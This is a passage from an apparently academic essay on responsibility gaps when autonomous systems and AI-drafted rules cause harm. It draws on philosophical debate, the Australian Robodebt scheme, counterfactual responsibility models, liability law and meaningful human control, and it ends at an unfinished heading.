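*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) supports this with the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but most people would hold them responsible because they knew a seizure was possible, were able to weigh the risk, and chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, and the owner of a self-driving car knows that it may hit someone. They do not know when or where, but they know, or should know, what kind of accident to expect. By the same reasoning, the harbour board is responsible because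 it knew that the software might set the limit too high and that fast ships can swamp small boats.

This argument also uses the example of child soldiers, but to support the opposite conclusion from Sparrow's. If an officer gives a child a gun and the child kills civilians, most of us would hold the officer responsible, even though the officer did not control the child.

A defender of Matthias can reply that the officer and the driver both did something wrong at the start. Nobody should arm a child, and people who are likely to have seizures should not drive. Suppose another driver had gone ten years without a seizure, took the prescribed medicine, and had permission to drive from a doctor and the licensing authority. Few people would blame this driver for the cyclist's injuries. A board that installs carefully tested software looks more like the second driver.

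*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats anyone who knowingly takes a risk as a candidate for punishment if the harm occurs, though punishment need not follow. That is hard to accept when the risk replaces a bigger one. The hospital that adopted the dosing program reduced serious errors. It would be strange to consider punishing it for the errors that remain while ignoring a hospital that kept the more dangerous method.

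*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that the argument also allows for gaps where the harm was unforeseeable. Almost any harm is foreseeable if described vaguely enough. The board could foresee that "a boat might capsize", but perhaps not that the software would treat a channel full of rowers as empty. So the choice to use a machine is a good basis for blame when people chose carelessly, for example if the board never asked whether the sensors could detect rowing boats. That may well cover most real cases, but not those where the choice was careful and, on the evidence available, right.

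### Gaps that are old or harmless

Other critics accept Matthias's conclusion but deny that it is a problem. Bridges and buildings occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and societies accept this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a careful version of this view. It would accept some harm from AI for which nobody is to blame, provided that people reduce the total risk, keep the risk to each individual as low as possible, and tolerate only failures that the technology makes unavoidable.

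Matthias himself gives the precedent of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss, much as it spreads the cost of other accidents through taxes and insurance.

Peter Königs similarly accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps, but holds that we need not see them as a problem. Champagne (2025), in *'Responsibility' plus 'Gap' equals 'Problem'*, objects that a gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne may be right about the word "gap", but Königs could call it an absence of responsibility instead, and we would still need to know whether that absence does harm.

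*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives two reasons to think that a responsibility gap might not matter. One purpose of blame is to prevent the same thing from happening again, and a programmer can often do that by repairing the system, even if no one deserves punishment. Another purpose is to affirm that the victim mattered, and people have other ways to do that, such as a funeral.

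The answer about prevention overlooks the people who build and buy the machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that if designers, regulators and operators can regularly escape blame, they will have less reason to be careful, and victims will be less likely to receive compensation. A repair also comes only after the first death, and only if someone has a duty to make it. The funeral is an even weaker substitute. Mourners affirm the value of the person who died, but the rower's brother may want the harbour board to affirm it. A moving funeral would not help him much if the board's lawyers were also telling him that the drowning had nothing to do with the board.

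Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they think the comparison to bridges works only if people already know what reasonable care requires. Engineers have been building bridges for so long that an inquiry can compare a fallen one with established practice. An inquiry into a harbour board that lets software reset its speed limits would have much less practice to draw on, and the dispute is over what the board should have done.

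The number of cases also matters. A society can treat an occasional collapse that is nobody's fault as bad luck, but this is harder if thousands of automated rules each cause a few injuries that no one need feel responsible for. That is a reason to develop standards of care quickly, but it does not show that somebody must be to blame for every injury that occurs after people have met those standards.

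### Too many people to answer

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks that when AI causes harm, the usual problem is that too many people are responsible. He uses "responsible" to mean answerable. He holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault.

His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck, despite taking all proper care. If the driver shrugged and put it down to chance, most of us would be appalled. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented it. They may want to hear this from him even if they already know it from the police.

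Kiener explains why the driver owes this by developing Gardner's idea that reasons do not disappear when people fail to act on them. A parent who does not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The lorry driver had a duty to guard against hitting people, and since he can no longer avoid hitting the child, the next best thing is to answer for it. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reactions, not as a proof.

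Many people can be answerable for harm that a machine causes. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, designed by Carol, speeds up on clear roads but sometimes mistakes a brief break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash. Adding testers, regulators and safety consultants does not reduce anyone's share, although those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer.

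On this view, an official who had a duty to guard against a harm must answer for it, even if the official's only part in it was to switch on a system that someone else built. If so, Matthias's conclusion is false in one important sense of "responsible", because answerability does not require the control that blame requires.

Kiener accepts that abundance brings its own difficulty, because it is impractical to make everyone answer but unfair to pick out a few. He suggests that someone could volunteer, which would let others demand answers from that person without being arbitrary.

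Kiener does not see what blame would add once everyone involved has answered to the victims and an inquiry has found that nobody was careless. This is his reply to those who believe in the gap and object that there is still nobody to blame. If the inquiry finds that somebody was careless, that person may deserve blame in the ordinary way.

I would be too quick to say that nothing remains, since answers can be honest and still tell the victim very little.

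Forty people could each truthfully tell the rower's brother that they took care and are sorry, and he might still never learn why the limit went up. Kiener's account allows for this, because he separates answering from being able to give a detailed explanation. Abundance ensures that there are people who must answer, but the moral accountability gap remains if none of them can explain much. This is a serious problem for rules, because someone who has to obey a rule, or suffers from it, needs to know the reasons for it and not only that its makers meant well.

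### Control instead of blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself:

1. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting for what a machine or an organisation did, but it is impossible to blame any human being for it.
2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
3. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
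4. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
5. So there are no responsibility gaps.

They think people believe in responsibility gaps because of two mistakes. One is to assume that somebody must be to blame whenever something terrible happens, when it may have been an accident. The other is to stop looking for who is to blame too soon. If a factory machine injures someone, its operators may have an excuse because safety officers never installed a guard, but then the safety officers are indirectly to blame. People who set up a machine to escape blame are to blame for doing that, so they can't use it as a loophole.

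People who think responsibility gaps exist can avoid the contradiction by changing the definition in premise 1. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which says there is a gap if nobody is responsible for what a machine did, but a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A gap in this sense does not imply that blame is fitting now, so the contradiction no longer follows.

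Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this comparison with human beings "the anthropomorphic mistake". They argue that a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and we do not think anything is missing when a young child does not deserve blame. But the comparison with an adult is relevant because the software took over an adult's job, which nobody would give to a young child. If a harbour master had raised the speed limit without checking for rowers, the brother would have had someone to blame. The board deprived him of that by automating the job, whatever kind of thing the software is.

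Veluwenkamp and Hindriks replace responsibility gaps with control gaps. A machine has a control gap if its control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. They compare a drunk driver, who exposes others to an unacceptable risk, with a sober one who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes. The drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home without hitting anyone. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive some human weaknesses that engineers could design out of machines.

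Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps. The harbour board's suppliers could add sensors that detect rowing boats. Or the board could cap the speed limit at 10 knots, let the harbour master overrule the software, or have rowers and ships use the channel at different times. People can act on this approach before anyone drowns, which is an important advantage.

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) later proposed splitting the concept of a responsibility gap in two. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, as when someone steps in chewing gum and the person who dropped it is long gone. A control misalignment occurs when control is not where it should be.

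These proposals are good guidance for engineers, but closing every control gap will not prevent all harm. The dosing program may carry an acceptable risk and still kill a patient. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call that death a blameless accident, like the sober driver's accident. A defender of gaps would agree that nobody is to blame but insist that something is missing. In a hospital, this disagreement may make little practical difference because both sides want the program to be as safe as possible, but it matters a great deal for weapons. If acceptable risk is all that matters, a sufficiently reliable autonomous weapon is permissible, whereas Sparrow would still ask who is responsible for the people it wrongly kills.

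### Many hands

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap is an old problem in a new setting. If only individuals can be responsible, the gap comes down to the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding a responsible individual when many people contributed to an outcome. If groups can be responsible too, the question is whether some group is responsible. Either way, Matthias's conclusion does not depend on anything specific to learning machines.

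*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes the problem of many hands from a true responsibility gap. In a case of many hands, several people are responsible, and it is hard to find out who is responsible for what. In a true gap, nobody is responsible. The paper's example of many hands is the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster, in which one crew member was asleep and had left the doors open, somebody else had not checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. List, however, thought that individual responsibility for the same disaster fell short of what seemed due. So even after a full inquiry, people can disagree about whether a case involves many hands or a gap.

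The problem of many hands cannot fully explain the responsibility gap, because the gap can also arise when only one person is involved. Suppose a fisherman writes his own autopilot, trains it on his own trips and uses it alone. It learns to cut across a bay to save fuel, and one day it hits a swimmer. Nobody else contributed, but if the fisherman took every reasonable care, it is as hard to say whether he is to blame for what the autopilot learned as it would be if many people had built it.

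For rules, though, Llorca Albareda's suggestion is often the more useful starting point. A regulation drafted with a language model involves the model's developer, an agency's staff, its lawyers and a minister. When the regulation does harm, there is a good chance that one of them overlooked something they should have noticed. An agency that announces a responsibility gap before anyone has investigated may only be protecting its staff.

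### Tragic choices

In 2022 Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because they spare people tragic choices. A choice is tragic if every option sacrifices something of great moral importance. Suppose a health ministry has to write a rule for allocating ventilators during a shortage. Giving priority to younger patients would save more years of life, while drawing lots would treat everyone equally. Whatever the officials choose, some patients will die who would have lived under the other rule, and the officials may feel guilty for years. If a machine made the choice and nobody was responsible for the result, the officials would avoid both the decision and the guilt.

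This objection is to the assumption, which underlies the whole debate, that it is always better for someone to be responsible. That assumption seems too strong. An official's guilt does not help the people who died, and many armies and hospitals have good reason to worry about how terrible decisions affect the people who make them.

The best answer is that the officials get the relief while others bear the loss. A patient's family may want someone to explain to them in person why the ministry preferred younger patients, and their claim to an explanation is stronger because the choice was painful. The machine also would not remove the choice entirely, because it needs a goal. Officials who told it to save as many years of life as possible would already have made the tragic choice. If they left the goal vague, the machine would settle a main trade-off that no person had accepted, which would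 breach the authority claim.

Officials can also lighten the burden without creating a responsibility gap. A committee can share a decision, and a ministry can draw lots, as cities do for school places, while a minister publicly explains that choice. Danaher's argument is therefore more persuasive about guilt than about answerability. It may be good if nobody has to feel guilty about a ventilator rule that was as fair as possible, but someone can still be required to give reasons for it.

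### If nobody is to blame

The accountability claim says both that people are responsible and that nothing else is. Responsibility gaps, cases in which no person is responsible, cast doubt on the first part but are compatible with the second. The first clause of the Montréal Declaration's article on responsibility can likewise be true even if such gaps exist.

Whether humans can always answer for the harm that new technologies do depends on what answering means. If it means deserving blame, they can't always, because when everyone has taken proper care and a machine does less harm than the alternative, some of the remaining harm is nobody's fault. This was already true of bridges and lorries. If answering means owing the victims an account, humans can answer in every case, provided that Kiener is right that people can owe one without being at fault. If it means paying, the law can decide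 who pays, whether or not anyone is to blame.

The accountability claim is most defensible as a demand on people who are about to use a machine. Before the harbour board switches on its software, it should decide who will explain the limits and make sure that this person will be able to. Champagne and Tonkens propose something similar for weapons in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This would make it fairer to demand answers from that person, and perhaps a resignation, but it would not make them guilty of something they could not have prevented.

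Rules also differ from single accidents in that they usually stay in force long enough for their makers to learn from them. The board may have had an excuse when the first rower drowned. If it left the software unchanged and a second rower drowned the following month, it could no longer plead ignorance, and the responsibility gap would have closed. But people can learn from a fault only if it lasts long enough for them to notice it. If a machine rewrote its rules every few days, each death could result from a different rule, and its owners could plead ignorance every time.

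## Assigning the consequences to people

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, Australia's government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had claimed social security benefits, many of whom owed nothing. Officials wrote the rule behind the demands and a computer applied it using simple arithmetic, so nobody could blame a learning machine for doing something unexpected. Even so, it took years to establish who had done what, and very few people faced any penalty.

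### The Robodebt rule

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reproduced in the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains how the rule worked. By law, each benefit payment depended on what the person had earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and billed the person for the difference, plus a 10 per cent penalty.

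Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the practice, had worked full time for the first half of a financial year and claimed a student benefit in the second half. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes her evidence to the Commission. With invented round figures and a simplified benefit, a case like hers works out as follows:

1. A worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000. She then stops work to study, and receives a benefit of $430 a fortnight for the other 13.
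2. The system spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight.
3. Students may earn $400 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents for each dollar above that. The system therefore counts $600 too much income and decides that each payment should have been $300 lower.
4. Over 13 fortnights this comes to a debt of $3,900, and the penalty raises it to $4,290.

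The student earned nothing while she was on the benefit, so she actually owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but hardly any recipients did. According to The Conversation, fewer than 3 per cent of people who had earnings while on youth payments had a stable income over the year. The department could have known this would be a problem. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with ones that staff calculated by hand, and more than 95 per cent differed, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Commission's report.

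Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week, and officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a Royal Commission, estimates that the scheme raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. The scheme was supposed to save $4.8 billion, but the Commission put its net cost at $565 million. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme who had killed themselves.

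### Who was at fault

The idea came from a branch of the Department of Human Services that was under pressure to find savings. Two of its officials, neither of them a lawyer, thought the law already allowed averaging, because one provision permits it in limited circumstances. The Commission found no evidence that they knew at that stage that their plan was unlawful. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned in 2014 that averaged debts might not be consistent with it. Officials at Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from the proposal. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 said the government would not change how it assessed income.

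The Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had signed an earlier document saying the plan needed new legislation. The Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why that need had disappeared. It accepted that Marise Payne, the human services minister, was entitled to rely on what her officials had written.

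Later checks failed too. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice and then explained it away. The Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts, and ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the firm's bill but never asked for a final version.

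Humans wrote the whole Robodebt rule, but it fits the definition of a human-made rule poorly. People chose the aim, and some understood the trade-off. But only parliament had the power to change the legal method for calculating benefits, and it never voted on averaging. Cabinet approved a description that left averaging out.

The Commission referred six people, including Morrison and Campbell, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. One reason, Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, was that it could not impose sanctions. It later reversed that decision and set out its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* in March 2026. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and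 that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigators called both acts serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions made during the investigation were not admissible in a criminal trial.

By then every investigation arising from the Royal Commission had finished without criminal charges, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). The Australian Public Service Commission had found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials broke the public service's code of conduct, but it could penalise only those still in the service.

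The victims did receive money. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records about $112 million in payments in 2022 and another $475 million that a court approved in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share the second sum. That averages $3,800 each. The money comes from taxpayers, who include the victims. In 2017, the government took $11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse. She told a reporter that she was disappointed but not surprised that nobody would get into trouble.

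### Two factories and a river

Robodebt involved so many people that it is a clear case of the problem of many hands. In such cases, nobody may meet the test for responsibility, or several people may meet it and blame one another. Jiang and Naumov (2025) call the first a responsibility gap and the second diffusion of responsibility, and their paper, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, gives a precise test for telling them apart.

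The test is counterfactual responsibility. A person is counterfactually responsible for a harm if it happened and they could have done something that would have prevented it no matter what everyone else did. The test is based on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 to argue against it.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates the test with two factories beside a river, an example adapted from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. It takes 15 kilograms of a pollutant to kill the fish. Suppose factory A has 20 kilograms, factory B has 10, and both dump everything. The fish die, and only A is counterfactually responsible. A could have saved the fish by not dumping, because B's 10 kilograms would not have killed them. B could not have saved them, because it had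 no way to stop A from dumping enough to kill them.

If each factory has 10 kilograms to dump, the fish die only if both dump. Either factory could have saved them, so both are responsible. This diffusion of responsibility lets each factory blame the other.

If each factory has 20 kilograms and they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive. If both dump, each can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway, and neither is counterfactually responsible. The result is the same if only A dumps, because A could not have been sure that B would hold back. That is hard to accept, since A alone killed the fish, and they would have lived if A had not dumped. A lack of counterfactual responsibility is therefore a poor excuse, and a court concerned with who caused the harm would ignore it.

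Making the factories decide in turn reduces the gap. Suppose A goes first and B sees what A has done. If A holds back and B dumps, B is now responsible, because it knew that it could save the fish. If A dumps, the gap remains, because B can no longer save the fish and A could not have guaranteed their survival when it chose. But by holding back, A could have made sure that somebody would be responsible for any harm. Jiang and Naumov say A therefore has second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. They compare A to a conference organiser who never assigns a paper to a reviewer. The organiser is at fault for the missing review, since no reviewer was asked to write one.

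Having people decide in the right order can sometimes eliminate the responsibility gap. In another example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance contest that requires a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. If they all choose their costumes separately and nobody matches, none of them could have guaranteed a match. If the two men choose first, Ann can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team fails.

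### A committee votes on a rule

The same reasoning applies to committees. Suppose three members vote on a harmful rule that needs two votes to pass. In a secret ballot, no member can guarantee that the rule fails, because the other two can outvote them, so nobody is counterfactually responsible, whatever the count. If the members vote aloud in order, whether anyone is responsible depends on how each of them votes.

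| Votes of A, B and C | Who is counterfactually responsible for the rule |
|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Nobody |
| Yes, yes, no | Nobody |
| Yes, no, yes | C |
| No, yes, yes | B and C |

Voting in order makes someone responsible when the first two members, A and B, disagree, but leaves a responsibility gap when they both support the rule. A and B then have second-order responsibility, because either could have avoided the gap by voting no. Jiang and Naumov prove more generally that when people each act once in a fixed order, someone is always responsible at some level no higher than the number of people.

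It would be odd to conclude that nobody is responsible, in the ordinary sense, for a bad rule that passed unanimously. Other researchers apply a more lenient version of "could have done otherwise", under which people are responsible if they did not take the action most likely to prevent the harm. By that standard, every member who voted yes is responsible. The stricter test is still useful because it predicts which excuses people will make, such as "it would have passed without me", which is often true.

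The result changes if a minister must sign the committee's rule before it takes effect. She could have stopped any harmful rule that passes, so at least one person is always responsible for it. But if the committee rejects a rule that would have saved lives, the minister has nothing to sign, and the committee can say that it could never have guaranteed her signature. Jiang and Naumov find this pattern in American states where both a clemency board and the governor must agree to spare a prisoner. If the board refuses and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither was counterfactually responsible for the execution, and having the governor decide first would not help. Requiring more people to approve rules therefore makes it easier to find someone responsible for a bad rule, but often harder when a good rule is blocked.

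Giving one person the whole decision avoids both gaps and diffusion, but few people would accept a dictator for the sake of clear responsibility. Other procedures also avoid both, though they can be hard to identify. A procedure has no gaps if, for every harmful combination of actions, at least one person could have prevented the harm however those who acted later responded. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The number of combinations grows from eight when three people vote yes or no to about a trillion when forty do.

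Their model also assumes that people know what those before them have done, but in Robodebt they often did not. The Cabinet committee could have refused the proposal, so it meets the test for counterfactual responsibility, but most of its members did not know that the proposal depended on averaging. A sequence of decisions makes people answerable for what they allow only if they can see what they are allowing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching any legal advice about the need for new legislation to proposals that go to Cabinet. If the 2014 advice had been attached, ministers could not have claimed so easily that they did not know.

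### Paying without blame

Under strict liability, the law makes someone pay for a harm even if nobody was careless. In England, someone who keeps a tiger must normally pay if it escapes and bites a neighbour, however strong the cage was.

A legislature could apply the same idea to the harbour board. The brother of the drowned rower would only have to show that the software's speed limit led to the drowning. Because the board would pay for any accidents, it would have a reason to consider rowers before installing the software. But it could treat the payments as a running cost, buy insurance, and never find out why the limit went up. The brother would be better off financially, but he might learn nothing more about his sister's death.

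The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

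This helps most when something is wrong with the product. The hospital's dosing program makes fewer serious errors than doctors do, so a court might well decide that it is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. The family of the patient it killed would then get nothing under the directive. A manufacturer can also usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may limit this defence. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses, such as a false debt. It would also be hard to argue that a harmful regulation is a defective product just because a language model drafted it.

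In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made the proof easier. For example, if a bank ignored its legal duties when using an AI system to assess loans, and the system wrongly rejected an applicant, a court could under certain conditions have presumed that the bank's fault led to the rejection. The proposal would have come closer to establishing blame than the product directive does, because courts would have had to examine what people did wrong. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against organisations that use AI badly therefore still depend largely on national law, which varies.

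In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline at fault without identifying an individual who was. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts, and it told him that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page of the airline's website, they could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

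The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so this was not strict liability, but it did not have to say which employee had been careless. The case is a small example of what List wanted for the ferry company, where an organisation is at fault even if no one person's fault matches the harm. Moffatt got no explanation of why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked.

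### Whether rule-makers answer for bad rules

Unlike an airline whose chatbot makes a mistake, lawmakers hardly ever have to pay for their mistakes. In many democracies, nobody can sue legislators over how they voted. The US Supreme Court extended this protection to local politicians in *Bogan v. Scott-Harris* (1998). The city of Fall River, Massachusetts, had abolished a department whose only employee was Janet Scott-Harris, and a jury found that officials had acted partly to punish her for something she had said. The Court held that the mayor and a council member were immune because passing a budget is a legislative act, whatever the motive.

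Regulators are a little more exposed. People can sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but not for choices that involve policy judgement. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine claimed that officials had licensed it without test data that the regulations required. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory requirement. If the officials had written a regulation that required too little testing, the family would probably have had no case, because that choice would have involved policy judgement.

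Robodebt's victims got their money back because averaging their incomes to calculate debts broke the law. If parliament had passed a statute allowing it, the debts would probably have been lawful, and the government might not have owed anyone a refund. The Commission thought such a statute would have met strong opposition, which is a good reason to require a vote. But the calculation would have been just as unfair to a student who earned nothing while she was on benefits.

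Individual officials can be liable for misfeasance in public office if they harm someone by deliberately misusing their power or by knowingly or recklessly exceeding it. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the new compensation, lists both misfeasance and "ministerial incompetence" among the issues. Incompetence alone would not be enough for a misfeasance claim. The case was settled, so the government paid and no minister or official had to.

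There are reasonable arguments for these immunities. Almost every rule makes someone worse off, and a legislator who could be sued by all of them might never vote for anything controversial. A single bad rule can also cost far more than any politician owns. Some complain that immunity lets lawmakers escape the consequences, and the usual reply is that voters can remove them. The Commission left the question of Payne's ministerial responsibility to parliament and the electorate.

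Elections are a crude way to make anyone answer for a rule. Australian voters re-elected the government in May 2019, while the department was still averaging incomes. They voted it out in May 2022, before the Royal Commission was established. The number of people with unlawful debts equalled about one in forty registered voters, and the other voters had many more issues to consider. An election also cannot punish an official or a retired minister.

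This weakens the argument that people should make the rules because only people can be held accountable. If lawmakers rarely pay compensation or face punishment for bad rules, a machine's inability to do either matters less than it first seems. The argument is stronger when accountability means explaining decisions. The Royal Commission could question ministers and officials under oath and reject the answers it did not believe. A log of the Robodebt system would have shown that it divided people's incomes by 26, but not that officials had removed the word "averaging" from the proposal after lawyers objected to it.

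## Whether human approval amounts to human control

Ministers could hardly do their jobs without relying on what their officials write, as Marise Payne did over Robodebt. Officials who mislead a minister are to blame for it, but a minister misled by a language model's draft has no such person to blame. The usual solution is to have a person check the model's work and sign it.

An official who approves a regulation is answerable for it, even if they never read the draft, because the public can properly ask them why the rule says what it says. Their signature is more like that of an engineer who vouches that a bridge will stand up than that of a notary who vouches only that the right person signed a will. Whether the official is also to blame for harm the rule does depends on what they could have known and changed. Someone who had ten minutes to approve 200 pages may be to blame only for agreeing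 to work that way.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions from which a person can oversee a machine. A harbour master who approves every speed limit the software proposes before it takes effect is "in the loop". One who watches the software and steps in when something looks wrong is "on the loop", and one who only sets its goals and reviews the results each month is "over the loop". We cannot judge how much control a person has from these labels alone, because a harbour master who has to approve a new limit every hour, day and night, may have less control than one who thinks hard about the goals once a month.

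### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it won wide support although nobody had worked out in detail what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that a person can be in the loop and still do no more than press a button when a light comes on.

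Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may see an injured neighbour in the street and know that he should help, but be unable to go out. On this theory he is not responsible, because his behaviour does not respond to reasons well enough. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are the brainwasher's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful control.

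The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that if either had been different, its behaviour would have changed to match. Doing what people want today is not enough. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

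The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helped to design or use the system can understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person may have acted much earlier, like the driver with epilepsy who chose to set out despite the risk of a seizure. Similarly, pilots are supposed to check before a flight that their instruments will let them do what they ought to do.

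The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both what a system can do and their own responsibility for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know how often it picks the wrong target but assume that commanders will allow for this. The commanders accept that they are responsible for the weapon but think it is more accurate than it is. Nobody meets the condition, although the two groups together have the understanding it requires.

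A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is guilty of the attack.

### An official approves a draft

Suppose a language model drafts a regulation that limits delivery robots to 50 kilograms, and an official approves it, thinking the limit sounds about right. The model fails the tracking condition if it chose that number only because similar rules in its training text often used it. Like the program that looked for snow, it would have reached an acceptable answer by responding to the wrong thing.

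The official can test for this by telling the model that the department now cares more about deliveries to housebound people, or by giving it hospital data showing twice as many injuries, and seeing whether the limit moves in the right direction. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* similarly recommends asking a model the same question several times with slightly different instructions, since inconsistent answers can reveal uncertainty. If the limit stays at 50 kilograms whatever she tells the model, it is not tracking her reasons. She can still adopt the limit if she works out a justification herself, because the process as a whole then responds to reasons through her.

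She can sign the regulation without meeting the tracing condition, which requires her to know how the model tends to go wrong and who would suffer if it did. She knows that the public will hold her responsible for the limit, but she may wrongly believe that the model analysed the injury data. The model's developers may know that it tends to copy numbers from older rules, but they have never heard of this regulation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an organisation also fails the condition if it names a responsible manager who can neither understand the system nor change it.

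The theory requires a system to track human reasons but doesn't specify whose. A model trained by its maker to prefer light regulation tracks the maker's reasons, even if no legislator shares them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people have to settle whose reasons are relevant in each setting. For a regulation, the relevant reasons should be those of the people with the authority to make it. Otherwise a software company could have meaningful human control over a country's rules.

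### How well people catch a machine's errors

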